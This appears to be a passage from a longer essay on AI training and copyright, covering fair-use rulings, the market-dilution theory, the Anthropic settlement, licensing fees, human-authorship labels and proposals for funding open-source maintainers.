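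Copyright is meant to motivate people to create new work. Writing a novel can take years but copying one costs almost nothing, so without legal protection a rival could sell the same book for less and the author might earn too little to write another. The law therefore gives her control over copies. Readers pay more for each book, but more people can afford to write. Because these restrictions also burden later writers, copyright covers an author's words but not her ideas, and it eventually expires. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, points out that American copyright originally lasted 14 years and now lasts until 70 years after the author's death.

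The theory concerns extrinsic rewards, and it works best for people whose decision to write depends on the money. Suppose a novelist values the time a book takes at $10,000 and the enjoyment of writing it at $6,000. She will write it if she expects to earn $5,000, but not if competition from AI cuts that to $3,000. A novelist who values the enjoyment at $12,000 will write the book in either case.

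### Schoolchildren and machines

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test to AI training and disagreed about how to treat competition from AI.

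In the first case, authors sued Anthropic over the books it used to train Claude. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it used the books for a new purpose. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. The authors had complained that AI would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works", according to Law360.

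Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this comparison two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He reasoned that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that one person can use to generate countless books. Even if none of those books copies an existing one, a reader who buys a machine-written romance may not buy a human-written one. He called this harm market dilution. He expected it to affect typical romances and spy novels more than memoirs or classics, and thought it could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed".

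The Copyright Office had also rejected the comparison with human learning a month earlier, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. It argued that a student can't copy a whole library for her own education and that people remember what they read imperfectly, whereas a company makes perfect copies to train a model that writes at superhuman speed.

Chhabria has the better argument about motivation. Human newcomers have to put in much the same work as the authors they compete with, so fewer people start writing when earnings are too low to justify a year's work. Someone who can generate a novel in an afternoon can keep publishing long after other authors have stopped breaking even. But Alsup is right that copyright doesn't normally protect authors from competitors who write different books, and readers may benefit from those books.

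### Why the authors lost

Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta. The thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, had based their case on two other kinds of harm. They argued that Meta's model, Llama, could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert could get more than 50 words of any book out of it. They also argued that they had lost licence fees. Chhabria considered this circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, so the owner would win every case.

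The plaintiffs barely mentioned dilution. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3, and they offered no figures in reply. Chhabria listed what he would have needed to know: whether Llama could write books, whether those books competed with the plaintiffs', how many sales they took, and how much of the damage came from training on copyrighted books. The last question matters because a model trained only on books out of copyright might also flood the market, though probably with worse novels.

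Later research answers some of this. The sales figures for self-published novels suggest that AI books take sales from other books, although AI may not be the only cause of the fall in sales. In the style experiment, further training on an author's complete works made the AI passages much more appealing to trained writers. But the ordinary models had almost certainly learned from copyrighted books already, so the experiment is evidence only about the effect of additional training on such books.

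A large enough loss of sales can defeat a fair use defence without evidence that anyone stopped writing. Chhabria presumes that lower sales will lead to less writing. This is the least certain step in the argument, because established authors on Amazon have kept up their output of books written without AI.

Dilution does the most harm to new writers, who can't sue Meta for copying books they haven't published yet. The famous authors who sued probably lose least, because they have loyal readers. Even a victory for authors might not help beginners much. Chhabria stresses that a company that loses on fair use can usually keep using the books if it pays for a licence. Machine-written novels would then keep appearing, and a writer without a book to license would get no fee.

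### Dilution since 2025

The Copyright Office had accepted the dilution theory before Chhabria ruled. It argued in a report that the law refers to any "effect" on the market, and that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would leave fewer sales for human-written ones. It admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* objected that no court had endorsed the theory. The Office's opinion doesn't bind judges, and the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office the day after the report came out, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

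On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company, had trained a search engine on material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, a rival service, and the court decided that this wasn't fair use. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, and ROSS had copied 2,243 of them, according to R Street Institute. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

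ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw did. Its search engine didn't write anything that could flood a market. The court emphasized that this wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, although lawyers expected people to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues on behalf of rights holders that the reasoning should apply to generative AI too.

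The next test is in New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that 56 groups or individuals have filed briefs. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in its brief that companies can already buy licences for training. Kang's group, the Authors Alliance, opposes the dilution theory even though it speaks for writers. It warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it", so a rule against AI competition might later restrict people who learn from other people's books. At the start of December 2026 the court had not settled the question.

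### What the Anthropic settlement pays for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement received approval in July 2026. The settlement proposed in September 2025 came to about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees, for roughly 480,000 books. To qualify, a book had to be in one of the pirate libraries that Anthropic downloaded, have an ISBN or an Amazon identification number, and have had its copyright registered in the United States in time. Self-published and foreign authors often don't register, so many of the people who face the most competition from AI receive nothing from the settlement.

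For those who do qualify, $3,000 is about 30% of what a typical full-time American author earned from books in 2022, although many will have to split it with a publisher. But it's a single payment for existing books, and it compensates authors for piracy rather than for competition from AI. Under Alsup's ruling, an AI company can avoid piracy claims by buying one copy of a book and scanning it. Anthropic bought mostly used copies, and authors generally earn nothing when a book is resold. The settlement therefore does little to increase the reward for writing another book.

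### Who gets the licence fees

A licence could provide regular income, but so far much of the money has gone to companies with large collections. The U.S. Copyright Office cites reports that the picture agency Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in a year, and that the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million and didn't let its authors opt out. Reddit also keeps its licensing income, though volunteers wrote the posts.

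Novelists are harder to pay because many different people hold the rights to their books. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but then found that individual authors usually held the rights and no organisation could license them collectively. Divided among as many books as the Anthropic settlement covers, $100 million would come to about $200 per book. Chhabria expects publishers to acquire these rights and negotiate on a large scale if companies have no other legal way to use the books. Even then, a few hundred dollars would rarely decide whether someone writes a novel, and the fee wouldn't bring the author any readers.

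### Labels for human writing

Labels certifying that a person wrote a book are meant to restore credit rather than income. The Authors Guild introduced a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025, and Bluemoose Books plans its own stamp. The Guild's mark allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling. The Guild relies on authors' word instead of detectors, which can wrongly flag human writing, but this means a dishonest author can also get the mark.

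An imperfect label can still be informative. About 47% of new ebooks on Amazon in 2025 contained no detected AI text. If all of those books carried a label, and a quarter of the others carried it dishonestly, 78% of labelled books would be human-written. However, every book without the label would then contain AI text, so an honest author who didn't join the scheme would appear to have used AI. Easy, free access for beginners therefore becomes more important as a label becomes more successful.

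Labels also work only if readers care how a book was written, and buyers of cheap genre novels may not. Comparing sales of labelled books with those of similar unlabelled ones would help settle this.

### Paying maintainers

Whitacre divides funding for open source into commercial income, voluntary payments that earn companies public approval, and taxes. AI has reduced commercial income, at least for projects like Tailwind, so most proposals rely on voluntary payments and taxes.

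Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies track which packages their agents use and share subscription revenue with the maintainers, much as Spotify pays musicians. This would replace some of what maintainers lose when people stop visiting their sites, though going by their 84% threshold, the payments would probably have to be large to keep as many projects going.

If AI companies set aside 1% of a $20 monthly subscription and had 50 million subscribers between them, they would raise $120 million a year. Koren and colleagues count 392,828 projects that other projects depend on, so an equal split would give each about $305. If payments were instead based on use, and the most popular 1% of these projects accounted for half of all use, those projects would get about $15,000 each and the others about $154. At Tailwind Labs, $15,000 would cover only about three weeks of an engineer's salary.

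Payment by use also invites fraud. The U.S. Copyright Office mentions a musician whom prosecutors accused of making more than $10 million by faking streams of thousands of AI-generated songs, at other musicians' expense. A programmer paid by use could similarly have AI agents install her own packages repeatedly.

Whitacre once proposed that large cloud-computing companies add a charge for open source to their bills. He talked to a couple of them and learned how hard it was to get them to cooperate. He is now involved in two voluntary schemes. Companies that join the Open Source Pledge promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer the company employs, so a company with 100 developers would pay at least $200,000. Each company chooses the recipients, which favours projects it has heard of. The Open Source Endowment invests donations and spends the returns. This provides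 steadier funding, but with a 5% annual return the endowment would need $2 million to pay one maintainer $100,000 a year.

Whitacre quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's doubt that payments will ever be high enough "unless it is forced, taxed". Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which started in 2022, comes closest to this. It uses public money to pay for work on widely used software, including little-known packages, and by early 2025 it had spent more than €20 million on about 60 projects. That averages at least €300,000 a project, enough for serious maintenance, but the fund reaches a tiny fraction of the projects that others depend on. curl was among the first recipients, and its maintainers were still overwhelmed in 2026, though nobody in 2022 could have planned for the number of reports they now receive.

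### Thanks, readers and volunteers

Money can make up for lost sales and pay for time to work, but it's a poor substitute for an audience. A payment from an AI company wouldn't give the maintainers at EuroPython the human contact they missed, or show a novelist that her work matters to anyone.

Some of these rewards might be easy to restore directly. A coding agent could list the packages it chose, who maintains them, and how to thank them. This would give maintainers some credit and might help their reputations and job prospects. But agents might then send bug reports too, leaving maintainers with even more to read. Funders could also pay people for the time they spend bringing in newcomers. Paid help might let Clarkesworld resume its submission periods in other languages.

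The surveys of open-source contributors found no sign that payment crowds out voluntary work. The risk may be greater when a project pays only some of its volunteers. In 2006 some members of Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, raised money to pay its two release managers to work full-time for a month each. Other members objected, some did less work in protest, and the release came out about four months late. The payments may not explain the delay, because Debian had missed deadlines before without paying anybody.

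The effect of paying maintainers probably depends largely on what the money is for. Paying someone to handle security reports relieves volunteers of a chore and leaves them the work they enjoy. Paying for every accepted change puts a price on the enjoyable work and attracts people who generate hundreds of changes. Fixed grants seem safer than payment by results because maintainers can still decide what to work on.

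### The case for leaving things alone

Most of these schemes are based on the assumption that the losses from AI matter more than the gains, which include letting people make things they couldn't make before. Under the dilution theory, books that new authors make with AI harm existing authors, though some of these new authors may be beginners who will learn to write well. R Street Institute argues that competition isn't infringement and that copyright exists to promote progress. It cites the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on video recorders, which it thinks benefited the makers of films and programmes as well as viewers. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that video recorders couldn't produce new works, as AI can.

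Stronger rights could also protect large companies. The owners of big catalogues would collect most of the fees, and the richest AI companies could most easily afford to pay them. Several commenters told the Copyright Office that only certain developers could buy licences on the scale they need. A small company or a volunteer group building a free model might have to give up, leaving writers with a few powerful buyers. Chhabria suggests that judges could treat non-profit uses more leniently, which would help some of these smaller developers.

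Steady output is another reason to wait, at least in fiction. If authors keep writing despite lower earnings, higher payments would mostly benefit people who would have written anyway. But if fewer beginners are starting now, it may be hard to attract them by the time the number of books falls. The case for waiting is weaker for software maintenance, because a fault can affect millions of users at once and paying someone to fix it doesn't stop anyone else from writing a program.
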